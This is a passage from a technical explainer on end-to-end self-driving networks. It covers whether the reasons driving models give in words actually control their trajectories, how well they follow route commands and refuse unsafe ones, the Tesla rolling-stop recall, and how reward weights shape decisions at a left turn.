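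Both methods also alter the network they are used to explain. CW-Net replaces the scoring layer with one that imitates it, and an autoencoder passes on an imperfect reconstruction of its input. Average scores can stay almost the same while individual decisions change, particularly close ones. Before drawing conclusions, the engineer should replay the original recording through the altered network. If the altered network waits at the red light, it can't be used to explain why the original set off.

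If the altered network sets off, the engineer can hold one concept or feature at its average value and check whether the car waits. This counterfactual test changes values inside the network, so the engineer does not have to erase the pickup convincingly from every camera image. However, the resulting combination of values may be one that the network never produces by itself. As with image edits, the engineer also has to test changes to several concepts or features together.

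The two methods lead to different repairs. CW-Net can help engineers find a missing input, as it did with the cyclist, or a type of scene that needs more training examples. An autoencoder lets them intervene directly, but switching off a feature affects every scene in which it is active. Setting feature 58 to zero everywhere would remove a misleading cue about traffic lights, but also information the network uses to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

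In a network with separate heads, such as GTRS, engineers could instead cut only the link between feature 58 and the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard mention this possibility, but their reported results come from switching features off for all heads. Cutting the link would stop the vehicle ahead from influencing the traffic-light score through that feature. Other features for vehicles ahead carry some of the same information and might still influence the score. If the network had never learned to recognise the red light reliably, the repaired score would have little left to depend on, and the network would need further training.

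## Asking the car to give its reasons in words

Engineers can search a network for concepts by working out what its internal numbers stand for. They can also train it to produce readable outputs, such as a list of detected objects, a 3D model of the scene, or a sentence like "slowing down because the light is red". A sentence is the easiest of these to understand, but it is hard to check whether it gives the real cause of the car's action.

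### Tesla's case for extra outputs

A driving network turns its input into an internal state, a long list of numbers, and calculates the car's action from it. Engineers can attach other output layers to the same state and train each one on labelled examples. One layer might mark which parts of the space around the car are occupied, and another might generate text answers to questions.

In his October 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy asked how anyone debugs an end-to-end system. He answered that engineers can prompt the same network for other outputs, including a plain-language explanation of its decisions. He said this helps them interpret the network and "sort of gives some guarantees around the safety of the entire system".

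One of these outputs is a 3D scene built from Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged blobs of colour. If the car slows down unexpectedly, an engineer can rotate the scene and look for an obstacle. Elluswamy said in his February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, that the usual method can take half an hour to build such a scene, while Tesla's network takes hundreds of milliseconds. He said engineers can also read the network's reasoning and check whether it was consistent with what the car did.

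Such outputs are good for finding gaps worth investigating, such as a 3D scene that is empty where the camera image shows a pedestrian. They are much weaker evidence of what the car acted on, because they are auxiliary, and Elluswamy gave no figures on how often they agree with the car's driving. He also said that Tesla can attach the reasoning during training and detach it in the car. When it is detached, any sentence an engineer later generates from a recording comes from a calculation that the car never ran.

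### Three ways to connect a sentence to an action

Let h be the network's internal state. Part A of the network produces the action a, and part C produces the sentence c.

| Design | Action | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | a = A(h) | c = C(h) |
| Action first | a = A(h) | c = C(h, a) |
| Reason first | a = A(h, c) | c = C(h) |

In the side-by-side design, the part that writes the sentence and the part that chooses the action receive the same state but may use different information from it. The sentence could depend on the traffic light while the action depends on the vehicle ahead, and removing the sentence would not change the driving.

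Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware … Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, chose the action-first design, arguing that an explainer needs the decision as an input. Their network selects among four actions and 21 fixed reasons, including "traffic light is green". Using the action as an input makes it easier to select a reason that fits, even if that reason played no part in the decision. The team scores the reasons by agreement with human labels, which tests whether they are plausible but not whether they are faithful.

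Only the reason-first design lets the sentence influence the action, but the action part still receives h, so it can ignore the sentence. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) say that faithfulness would require the car to plan a right turn if an engineer overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right". The images must also have no way to bypass the sentence and restore the original path.

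Even a network that passed this test could mislead an investigator. It might generate "the light is green" because the vehicle ahead drove off, and then act on that sentence. The causal confusion would then occur when the network generates the sentence instead of when it chooses the action.

### Introspection and rationalisation

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which are based on the network's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify an action afterwards. They produced both kinds of explanation for a network that predicted a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video.

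This network used an attention map to weight different parts of the image. In one introspective version, the text generator used the same map. In another, the generator had its own map, and training penalised differences between the two maps. In the rationalising version, the generator also had its own map, but without that penalty. All three text generators also received the predicted acceleration and change of course.

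The training sentences came from people who watched almost 7,000 videos of human driving, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what each driver did and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are themselves rationalisations, because the writers could not know what the drivers were thinking. Nobody could supply training data that truly explained the network's own decisions.

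Three judges then rated explanations for 250 video clips. At least two of them accepted 66.0% of the explanations from the version with a penalty, 64.0% of the rationalisations and 62.4% of the explanations from the version with a shared map. The best and worst versions differ by only nine clips. The shared-map version is the most closely tied to the driving network. It came last, perhaps because that network also attended to places where a stop sign could have been but was not, which may have led the text generator to make errors. The judges could tell whether a reason suited the scene, but not whether it had affected the network's output.

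### Driving models that generate a reason first

Newer systems often combine driving and text in a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and outputs both language and a trajectory. Nvidia's Alpamayo family generates the reason first. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the process:

1. The network converts the camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens.
2. A language model uses these tokens to generate a short reason, such as "nudge right to avoid the construction barriers".
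3. A decoder receives the language model's internal values for the images, the motion and the reason. Starting from random noise, it produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which define the next 6.4 seconds of driving.

The people who wrote reasons for the training data could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Otherwise the network might have learned to justify an action with something that had not happened yet.

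After this training by imitation, the Nvidia team used reinforcement learning on a small version of the model. Rewarding good reasons, as graded by another AI model, raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the reasons then matched the car's planned trajectory less often, and the score for consistency between the two fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised that score to 0.85.

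The consistency reward is 1 if the trajectory's changes in speed and direction match those described in the sentence, and 0 otherwise. A network can get this reward by using the sentence to determine the trajectory, or by predicting the trajectory it will produce anyway and generating a matching sentence. Foutter and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

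Generating reasons can improve the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version trained without reasons. Foutter and colleagues call such reasoning functional, and distinguish it from faithful reasoning. They compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectory often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse, so at least some of the improvement must have come from something other than better reasons.

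### The time a reason takes

On a high-end Nvidia graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a trajectory with a 40-token reason. A similar model without reasons took 29 milliseconds. The Nvidia team gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, so adding one short sentence leaves almost no time to spare. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. At the same time per token, a 400-token reason would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel almost ten metres.

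*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, also describes long explanations as too slow for real-time use. Elluswamy suggests reasoning at length only when the situation needs it. But the network would have to recognise such a situation, and if it misread a traffic light, it might treat the situation as routine. Not generating the reasoning in the car saves time, but then the trajectory cannot depend on it.

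### Comparing the reason with the trajectory

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, a later model, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged each reason without using the trajectory, counting it as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. Fifty reasons failed, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a vehicle in the wrong lane. Of the 52 reasons for following a vehicle, 40 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes.

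Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a trajectory that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the other 74 (3%). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, though the numbers are small. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these figures do not measure how often mismatches occur in ordinary driving.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, report a much worse result for the same model. For every scene in which the model's stated reason mentioned moving left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), about the rate expected by chance. The trajectory from AutoVLA, another team's model, did so in 187 of 202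 scenes (93%) from a different dataset, and in 66 of 74 (89%) from the scenes used for Alpamayo.

The endpoint is a crude measure, however, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was pointing. Yu and colleagues warn about this problem and judge the trajectories against the lanes on the map. Their comparison covers more kinds of manoeuvre, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the coin-toss figure probably exaggerates the mismatch.

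### Changing the reason

To find out whether the trajectory depends on the reason, Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, replaced the sentence and let the network plan again. Some networks react to any change of wording, so the team also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. For comparison, the team measured how far blanking the cameras moved the trajectory. The table gives the results in metres. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

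| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Deleting AutoVLA's written reason changed the trajectory more than replacing it with a different decision did. The trajectory seems to depend more on whether there is text in that position than on what the text means. So although AutoVLA's sentences usually match its turns, the sentences appear to do little to control the turns.

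Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting the reason changed the trajectory no more than paraphrasing it did, which suggests that the reason added little to what the images already provided. A contrary sentence, however, moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres on average. The released version of Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture but no reinforcement learning, responded much less to negation. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened the link between reason and trajectory.

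Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because 0.64 metres is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and the end of the trajectory moved by an average of 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. It would be better to compare the shift with the distance to a trajectory that obeyed the new sentence. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 60 metres in six seconds, but if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops after about 17. Compared with that difference of about 43 metres, a shift of 2.1 metres is small, although many of the edits called for less drastic changes than a full stop.

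Other tests of Alpamayo 1.5 have produced conflicting results. Yu and colleagues cite a simulator study, VLADriveBench, which found that the model's reasoning affects its actions, while ORION's does not. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 reasons that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and its trajectory did not change. They tried this in only one scene, so the result shows that the reason can fail to affect the trajectory, but not how often this happens.

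Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in a reason from the images and had the network generate a new reason and trajectory. The new reasons never mentioned the erased object, but the trajectories did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason for moving right. After the truck was erased, it gave another vehicle as its reason for moving left, yet the trajectory stayed about the same. The team does not report how often this happened.

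### What "the light is green" would tell an investigator

Suppose the car in the invented red-light case used a reason-first network and logged the sentence "go because the light is green". The light for its lane was red, so the sentence is wrong. It best fits the theory that the network treated the left-turn arrow as its own signal. But a network that had missed the red light or followed the pickup could have produced the same sentence, because in recorded driving, cars that set off at traffic lights usually have a green light.

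A sentence that did not mention the light would be just as hard to interpret. Nvidia's labelling rules favour the most immediate cause, so the label for a car waiting second in a queue should cite the stopped vehicle ahead, not the red light. A network trained on such labels might mention only the vehicle ahead even if it had detected the light.

Asking the network whether it would have stopped for a red light is unlikely to help. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in traffic scenes, including questions of this kind. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same language component, scored 70.6%. Across all the models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how closely the models' trajectories matched human driving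 (r = −0.1).

A more informative test would change the signal and the sentence separately. The engineer replays the recording with the turn signal either green, as it was, or edited to stay red, and supplies one of two sentences in place of the network's own:

| Turn signal in the images | Sentence supplied | If the car acts on the sentence | If it acts directly on the arrow | If it acts on neither |
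|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green arrow | "Go because the light is green" | Sets off | Sets off | Sets off |
| Green arrow | "Wait because the light is red" | Waits | Sets off | Sets off |
| Red | "Go because the light is green" | Sets off | Waits | Sets off |
| Red | "Wait because the light is red" | Waits | Waits | Sets off |

The two middle rows matter most because in them the image and the sentence disagree. They are also the least natural, so the engineer should try several paraphrases of each sentence. If the decoder starts from random noise, the engineer should also run each version several times, using the same set of noise samples for every version.

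If the car acts on neither the sentence nor the turn arrow, the engineer can remove the pickup from the images to find out whether the network was following it. If the car acts on the sentence, the engineer still has to find out why the network generated "green". Changing the arrow to red in the images and having the network generate a new sentence would show whether the word came from the arrow.

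## Telling the network which way to turn

Overwriting the reason a driving network generates has an uncertain effect on its path. Most networks also take a route command, an input designed for outside control. The command is meant to determine only which way the car goes at the next intersection, but even this is hard to guarantee.

### Why the image is not enough

Without a route command, training on squared error can average left and right turns into driving straight ahead. Suppose half the drivers at a crossroads steer left, at −0.5, and half steer right, at +0.5, on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). If a network outputs the steering value s for the view they share, its average squared error is

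½(s + 0.5)² + ½(s − 0.5)² = s² + 0.25

The error is smallest at s = 0, where it is 0.25. Turning left like half the drivers would give an error of 0.5. If 70% of the drivers had turned left, the best output would be −0.2, a slight left turn that no driver made. Absolute error would not help, because with an even split every value from −0.5 to 0.5 gives the same error.

A larger network would have the same problem, because a function gives only one output for each input.

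ALVINN steered in the direction of its most active output, so at a fork it oscillated between what Pomerleau called "two widely discrepant travel directions" instead of averaging them. In his thesis, he also considered a network with a single steering output. If some features of the image indicated a sharp left and others a hard right, that network would combine them into an "incorrect, straight ahead steering response". Pomerleau left the choice of direction at intersections to a separate program that reasoned with symbols.

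Newer networks that score candidate trajectories, or generate them from random noise, can also represent both turns. Such a network might turn left on one trip and right on the next, and drive both turns well, but the passenger still couldn't choose which way to go.

### Adding a route command

Codevilla and colleagues describe the driver's action as a function of two things, the observation and the driver's intention. The network sees only the first. They therefore recorded a command c that reveals the relevant part of the intention, and changed the objective of imitation learning to

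minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

The only new term is cᵢ. In the crossroads example, every driver given the command "left" steered at −0.5, so the best output for that view and command is now −0.5.

During recording, the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel as soon as the intended direction was clear. The four commands were to follow the road, or to turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. In the tests, a route planner issued the commands.

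Codevilla and colleagues tried two ways of using the command. In one, the network processes the command alongside the image and the speed, and combines all three before calculating the action. In the other, the last part of the network splits into branches, one for each command. The branches share image processing, and the command selects which branch controls the car.

The team trained these networks on two hours of human driving in one simulated town. It then tested them on 50 trips in that town and 50 in a new one, each with at least a kilometre between start and destination.

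| What the network receives | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| A vector pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% |
| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% |

Giving the network the direction of its destination hardly helped, because it did not learn to convert that direction into a series of turns. It eventually left the road to take a shortcut.

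The team also tested both designs on a one-fifth-scale truck, on a route with 14 intersections. The truck missed 11.1% of the turns with the command as an input and none with branches, although a turn counted as missed only if the truck failed it twice.

Handwritten rules may account for part of the branched network's success. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (Wang, Ścibior and Wood, 2019) reports that the released code contains extra rules that smooth the turns and keep the car from stopping. In the paper's tests in the training town, the branched network completed 84% of trips with these rules and 73% without them. A network with the command as a plain input completed 56%, so the branches still seem to help.

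However, each branch learns only from the recordings made under its own command. As a result, a car may learn right turns well and left turns badly, as Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed (2024) point out in *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning*. The design also needs a fixed list of commands, so it cannot accept a sentence that its designers did not anticipate.

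### Why a network may ignore the command

When the command is only one input among several, the network is "not forced to take the commands into account", as Codevilla and colleagues put it. Training increases an input's influence only where that improves the prediction. The command doesn't help between intersections, and at many intersections the image already shows what the driver will do, because the car is in a marked turning lane or has begun to turn.

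Suppose the image reveals which way the driver will go in 95 of 100 recorded approaches. A network that ignores the navigation command can then be wrong in at most five, so learning to use the command would reduce the training error only slightly. This resembles causal confusion, since the network responds to signs of the driver's intention rather than the intention itself. The fault appears only when the command is for a turn that the scene does not suggest.

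The way developers build datasets makes this worse. According to *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers of real-world datasets infer the command from the path the driver took. The command therefore always matches the path. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) also notes that each scene comes with only one command, so training never pairs the same view with a different command and path.

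Wu and colleagues tested whether driving networks follow route commands in 1,512 recorded intersection scenes, giving each network every command that the road layout allowed. Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores candidate trajectories, ended its four-second plan on the commanded route in only 69.6% of cases. These cases include the original commands, so if the planner followed nearly all of those, it must have followed only about half of the alternatives.

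The remedy is to train on the missing combinations. No driver had taken the other turns, so Wu and colleagues scored 4,096 candidate trajectories against each possible route and used the best one for each as the example to imitate. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in a driving simulator, calculating several possible futures for the same view and pairing each with its own instruction so that the image alone no longer determined the answer.

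With the added examples, Hydra-MDP followed 74.8% of the commands, and the team's own planner followed 87.6%, up from 73.9%. Both planners' driving scores on the same scenes fell by about three points out of 100. TransFuser, an older network, followed 81.5% of the commands, up from 67.5%, but its driving score dropped from 83.4 to 72.6. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower driving scores to the difficulty of turning, which leaves less room for error than driving straight on and which a planner avoids when it ignores a command to turn.

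### Current networks and changed commands

A command can also arrive too early or too late, or ask for a road that does not exist. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PlanContext*, gave 23 publicly available networks a changed command in an otherwise unchanged scene. The right response depended on the situation:

| Situation after the change | Right response | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The car can reach the new route within 2 seconds | Take it | 10.0% |
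| The new route is 4.5 to 8 seconds away | Keep to the road for now | 62.9% |
| No such road is within reach | Disregard the command | 73.3% |
| The car has already committed to its original route | Disregard the command | 35.0% |

The best network successfully took the new route in only 22.5% of cases. This test is stricter than the one by Wu and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The plans for both the old and the new command must be correct, and the new plan must also be safe and stay on the permitted road.

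The higher numbers in the other three rows are not good evidence of judgement, because a network that never used the command could pass all three if it drove well. DynVLA averaged 64.5% on them but never took an available new route. StateMLP, a simple network that plans from the car's own motion and the command, without camera images, has the opposite fault. It took the new route in 15.6% of cases, more often than many networks with cameras, but succeeded in only 8.7% of the situations where it should have held back.

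Networks with better driving scores did not respond better to commands. Every network that scored above 85 out of 100 for ordinary driving on these scenes took at most 1.8% of the new routes. This may be because the ordinary score uses only the original command, so a network can score well by predicting the driver's path from the scene.

A network that responds to the command may still fail to complete the turn. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had six leading networks drive through 269 turns in simulators built from real recordings. On average, they completed 36% of the turns. But on single recorded frames, where a network only has to plan the next four seconds, four of the six planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully.

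In most of these failures, the car left the road or hit something beside it. Late commands and inaccurate routes did not explain the failures. Small errors in the car's heading grew inside the intersection, as expected, since errors accumulate in imitation learning. Turning the car 4 degrees towards its vulnerable side at the entrance made three networks fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise completed. An observer who sees a car miss its turn therefore cannot tell whether the network did not respond to the command or responded but steered badly.

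### Spoken instructions

Vision-language-action models can accept instructions as ordinary sentences, which would let a passenger say "turn left here". A car that always turns left would pass a test of that instruction alone, so *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions in pairs. For example, the car starts twice from the same situation, once with "turn left" and once with "go straight", and has to carry out both instructions. Other pairs concern speed, overtaking or parking in a named space.

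In simulation, the best of the six main networks carried out 12.2% of individual instructions but never both instructions in a pair. Two others, Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo, each completed two of 192 pairs. Across all six, 93.2% of successes were in pairs where the network failed the other instruction.

This percentage alone does not establish that control through language is weak, although You and colleagues interpret it that way. Alpamayo 1.5 carried out about 8% of its instructions. If success on one instruction were independent of success on the other, about 92% of its successes would be paired with a failure, even if every instruction influenced its driving. The actual share was 87%. Because the networks failed so often, the paired results cannot distinguish ignoring an instruction from being unable to carry it out.

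They also made a more direct measurement, using 441 pairs of instructions in scenes from a Waymo dataset. The reference trajectories for the two instructions in a pair were almost 4 metres apart on average, but the trajectories that four networks planned for them differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres.

Such tests also have to hide other clues about the route. A network that receives a map route along with "turn left" may turn because of the map. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) describes a test that removes the map route, leaving the instruction as the only guide to the route. The test is designed to detect when a planner that relies heavily on images ignores the instruction and performs whatever manoeuvre the scene most strongly suggests.

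### Commands the car should refuse

A network that follows every command is also dangerous, because navigation systems make mistakes and passengers may ask for a turn where there is only a wall. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the commands in their simulated trips, the branched network with handwritten rules completed 19% of trips in the training town, down from 84%. The completion rate of the network with the command as a plain input fell from 56% to 13%, so the commands evidently had some effect on its driving.

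The team then trained a network to distinguish the command it receives from the command it should carry out. They copied recordings from stretches of road without an intersection, added false commands such as "turn left", and kept "stay in lane" as the command to carry out. They also removed the command to turn from recordings of real turns. With 10% of the commands changed, the new network still completed 83% of trips. When it reached a T-junction without receiving a command to turn, it turned right, while the older networks drove into the barrier.

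These examples teach a network to recognise that a road is missing, but not to refuse a turn when a pedestrian is crossing, because the simulated streets were empty. Renz and colleagues cover more kinds of danger. Their training data include instructions to drive onto the pavement or towards another vehicle, each labelled safe or unsafe. A switch in the input determines whether the network should plan every instructed manoeuvre, which is useful for testing, or reject unsafe ones.

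When a network should refuse a request, it must often also choose a safe alternative. You and colleagues included six situations in which following the request would have been unsafe or impossible. The six main networks fully succeeded only three times, each time by refusing. None of the 24 trials that called for a safe alternative succeeded. With so few situations, these results give only a rough idea of how current networks handle such requests.

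### What "turn left" leaves undecided

The car waiting to turn left at a green light gets the same command whether the oncoming van is four or six seconds away. The command gives the direction and helps to identify which signal applies, but the network must still determine who goes first, how large a gap is safe and when to stop waiting.

The 2017 experiments did not test these decisions. The drivers Codevilla and colleagues recorded in the simulator ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so the network had no examples of stopping for them. The team counted a trip as complete if the car reached its destination in time, and counted only collisions and leaving the lane as infractions. Gao and colleagues also counted a turn as completed even if the car ran a red light, because they wanted to test turning alone.

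A more detailed route can specify more of the path than a command such as "turn left", which is ambiguous where two roads branch off to the left. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* proposes giving the network turn-by-turn directions and a path to follow. But a network that depends on a supplied path also depends on that path's accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained a network and tested one version of it on 12 turns that an earlier version had driven cleanly. It managed 11 when the supplied route was accurate, but only two when the route lay metres off the lane at corners.

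Even a perfect route would not specify when the car should move. In the invented red-light case, the car followed the command to go straight, but it set off while its light was red. Developers could add a command such as "wait", but then a person or another program would have to decide when to send it.

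## Changing learned behaviour through data and rewards

If a network has learned to follow the vehicle ahead through a red light, its developers have no rule to delete, because the habit depends on many weights that also affect other behaviour. Instead, they can change the examples, the rewards and penalties, or the training procedure, and then train the network again. Training can alter any weight, so they also have to recheck behaviour they never meant to change.

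### The rolling stop that Tesla could disable

Hand-written software is easier to correct than learned behaviour. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its Full Self-Driving software was designed to roll through some stop signs. Tesla had added this function in October 2020, according to the report it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The function let a car cross an all-way stop, where every approaching road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

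The function had seven conditions. The driver had to have enabled it, the intersection had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be traveling below 5.6 mph. There could be no relevant moving cars near the intersection, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and no road entering the intersection could have a speed limit above 30 mph. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

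Tesla discussed the rolling-stop function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January and decided on the recall the next day. It knew of no related crashes and planned to disable the function through a software update in early February. This remedy was simple because engineers had written the rolling stop as a separate function.

Disabling the function removed only the rolling stops that Tesla had designed, so the recall did not end incomplete stops. A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections again included not stopping completely.

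In August 2023, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 of the software, which had learned from videos of human driving. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk's statement that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. Version 11 had contained more than 300,000 lines of C++, and version 12 kept almost none of them. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, but at one stop sign on the drive, the car slowed down and rolled over the painted line. Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data actually stop. This time, there was no function Tesla could disable to prevent rolling stops.

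### Common and incorrect, rare and correct

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers and whose approach competes with Tesla's, considers this a flaw in the objective of imitation learning. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz write that end-to-end training maximises P(y | x), the probability of the path y that a human would take given the preceding video x. They say this favours what is "common & incorrect", such as rolling stops, cutting into a queue and reckless driving, over what is "rare & correct".

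Suppose developers have 1,000 recordings of cars approaching similar stop signs, and 90% of the drivers rolled through without stopping. A network that fits these recordings exactly gives rolling through a probability of 0.9. If the car always takes the most likely path, it never stops, so it obeys the sign less often than the drivers it imitates. If it samples a path from these probabilities instead, it stops at one sign in ten.

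Filtering the recordings changes these probabilities:

| Rolling stops removed by the filter | Recordings left | Car takes the most likely path | Car samples a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 rolls, 100 stops | Always rolls | Rolls 90% of the time |
| 80% | 180 rolls, 100 stops | Always rolls | Rolls 64% of the time |
| 95% | 45 rolls, 100 stops | Always stops | Rolls 31% of the time |
| All | 100 stops | Always stops | Always stops |

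Filtering out 80% of the rolling stops does not change the behaviour of a car that always takes the most likely path. The car will stop fully only when fewer than 100 rolls are left, so that full stops outnumber them. With Elluswamy's figure of 0.5%, the same 1,000 recordings would contain 995 rolls and five full stops, and the filter would have to remove more than 990 of the rolls. Developers could instead count each full stop 200 times in training, but the network would then learn to stop from only five drivers and would also learn whatever else those five happened to do.

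Filtering out rolling stops also changes which intersections the network learns from. If drivers make full stops mostly when another car is coming, the filter removes most of the recordings of empty intersections. The network might then learn to stop for the other car and not for the sign.

Someone also has to define a full stop by specifying how long the wheels must stand still and how far from the line. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call this "glue code shifted to offline", meaning that the handwritten rules have moved from the car to the selection of its training data. Tesla does select its data, and its application for European approval, *Article 39*, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving". Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who had marked good and bad driving in video clips. Five said the clips regularly showed the software speeding,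 and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority. The company's decisions about which faults to pursue therefore partly determine what the network learns as good driving.

### Why developers still prefer data to code

The developers reply that most driving is harder to codify than stopping at a stop sign. In a post quoted by the blogger qwagrox, Elluswamy wrote that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that it is easier to learn them from data. His example is a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the driver can see far enough ahead to know that nobody is coming.

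A programmer would have to decide how large a puddle justifies the detour, how much clear road the detour needs, and how both thresholds change with rain, speed or a cyclist on the far side. Each threshold depends on the others, and the next road would present a different combination of conditions. A person looking at the scene makes the trade-off easily, and many recordings of such choices capture it without anyone stating it. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives another of Elluswamy's examples, judging whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay where they are.

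Even the rolling-stop function supports his case. Its conditions refer to "relevant" cars and "sufficient" visibility without defining either term numerically, so engineers needed some other source for those judgements.

When most drivers break a rule, that can also be a reason to doubt the rule. Tesla has asked European regulators to let its cars exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. Tesla reports that it took a random sample of 708 cases in which its system was over the limit, and that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car drove no faster than the median of the traffic around it. By Mobileye's standard, such speeding is common but incorrect. But a car that keeps strictly to the limit while everyone overtakes it may also create danger.

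This is a strong argument for learning how to pass a puddle, but a weak one for learning how to treat a stop sign, because the stop sign rule fits in one sentence. The recordings don't distinguish the two cases, since drivers often make sensible detours and often roll through stop signs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) raise a further objection in *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* How fast a car should pass parked vehicles on a residential street, where a child might run out, is a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and they want society to have a say in it through regulation. When a network learns by imitation, the trade-off is set without anyone deciding what it should be.

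However, Mobileye's objection applies to pure imitation, and Tesla had already departed from that with its extra training on stop signs. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz themselves point to the usual remedy, a reward that separates correct from incorrect behaviour.

### How the weights in a reward decide a turn

Consider again the car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Suppose it earns 1 point for completing the turn and loses w points if it causes a collision or forces someone to brake hard. If the chance of that is p, entering the gap is worth 1 − wp on average. Waiting is worth 0. The table uses invented probabilities:

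| Gap | Chance of conflict | w = 20 | w = 100 | w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 seconds | 4% | 0.2, enters | −3, waits | −39, waits |
| 6 seconds | 2% | 0.6, enters | −1, waits | −19, waits |
| 8 seconds | 0.2% | 0.96, enters | 0.8, enters | −1, waits |

With a weight of 20, the car pushes into every gap, but with 1,000 it waits forever if no gap in the traffic is longer than eight seconds.

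To get the second, cautious car moving, developers could subtract 0.05 points for each second of waiting. If each later second counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the total penalty for waiting forever is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 points. The car will now enter the eight-second gap, because entering scores −1 and waiting forever scores −5. But the same penalty makes the car with a weight of 100 less safe. On a busy road where no gap is longer than 5.5 seconds, that car will now enter a 5.5-second gap, because entering scores −3, even though doing so has a 4% chance of causing a conflict.

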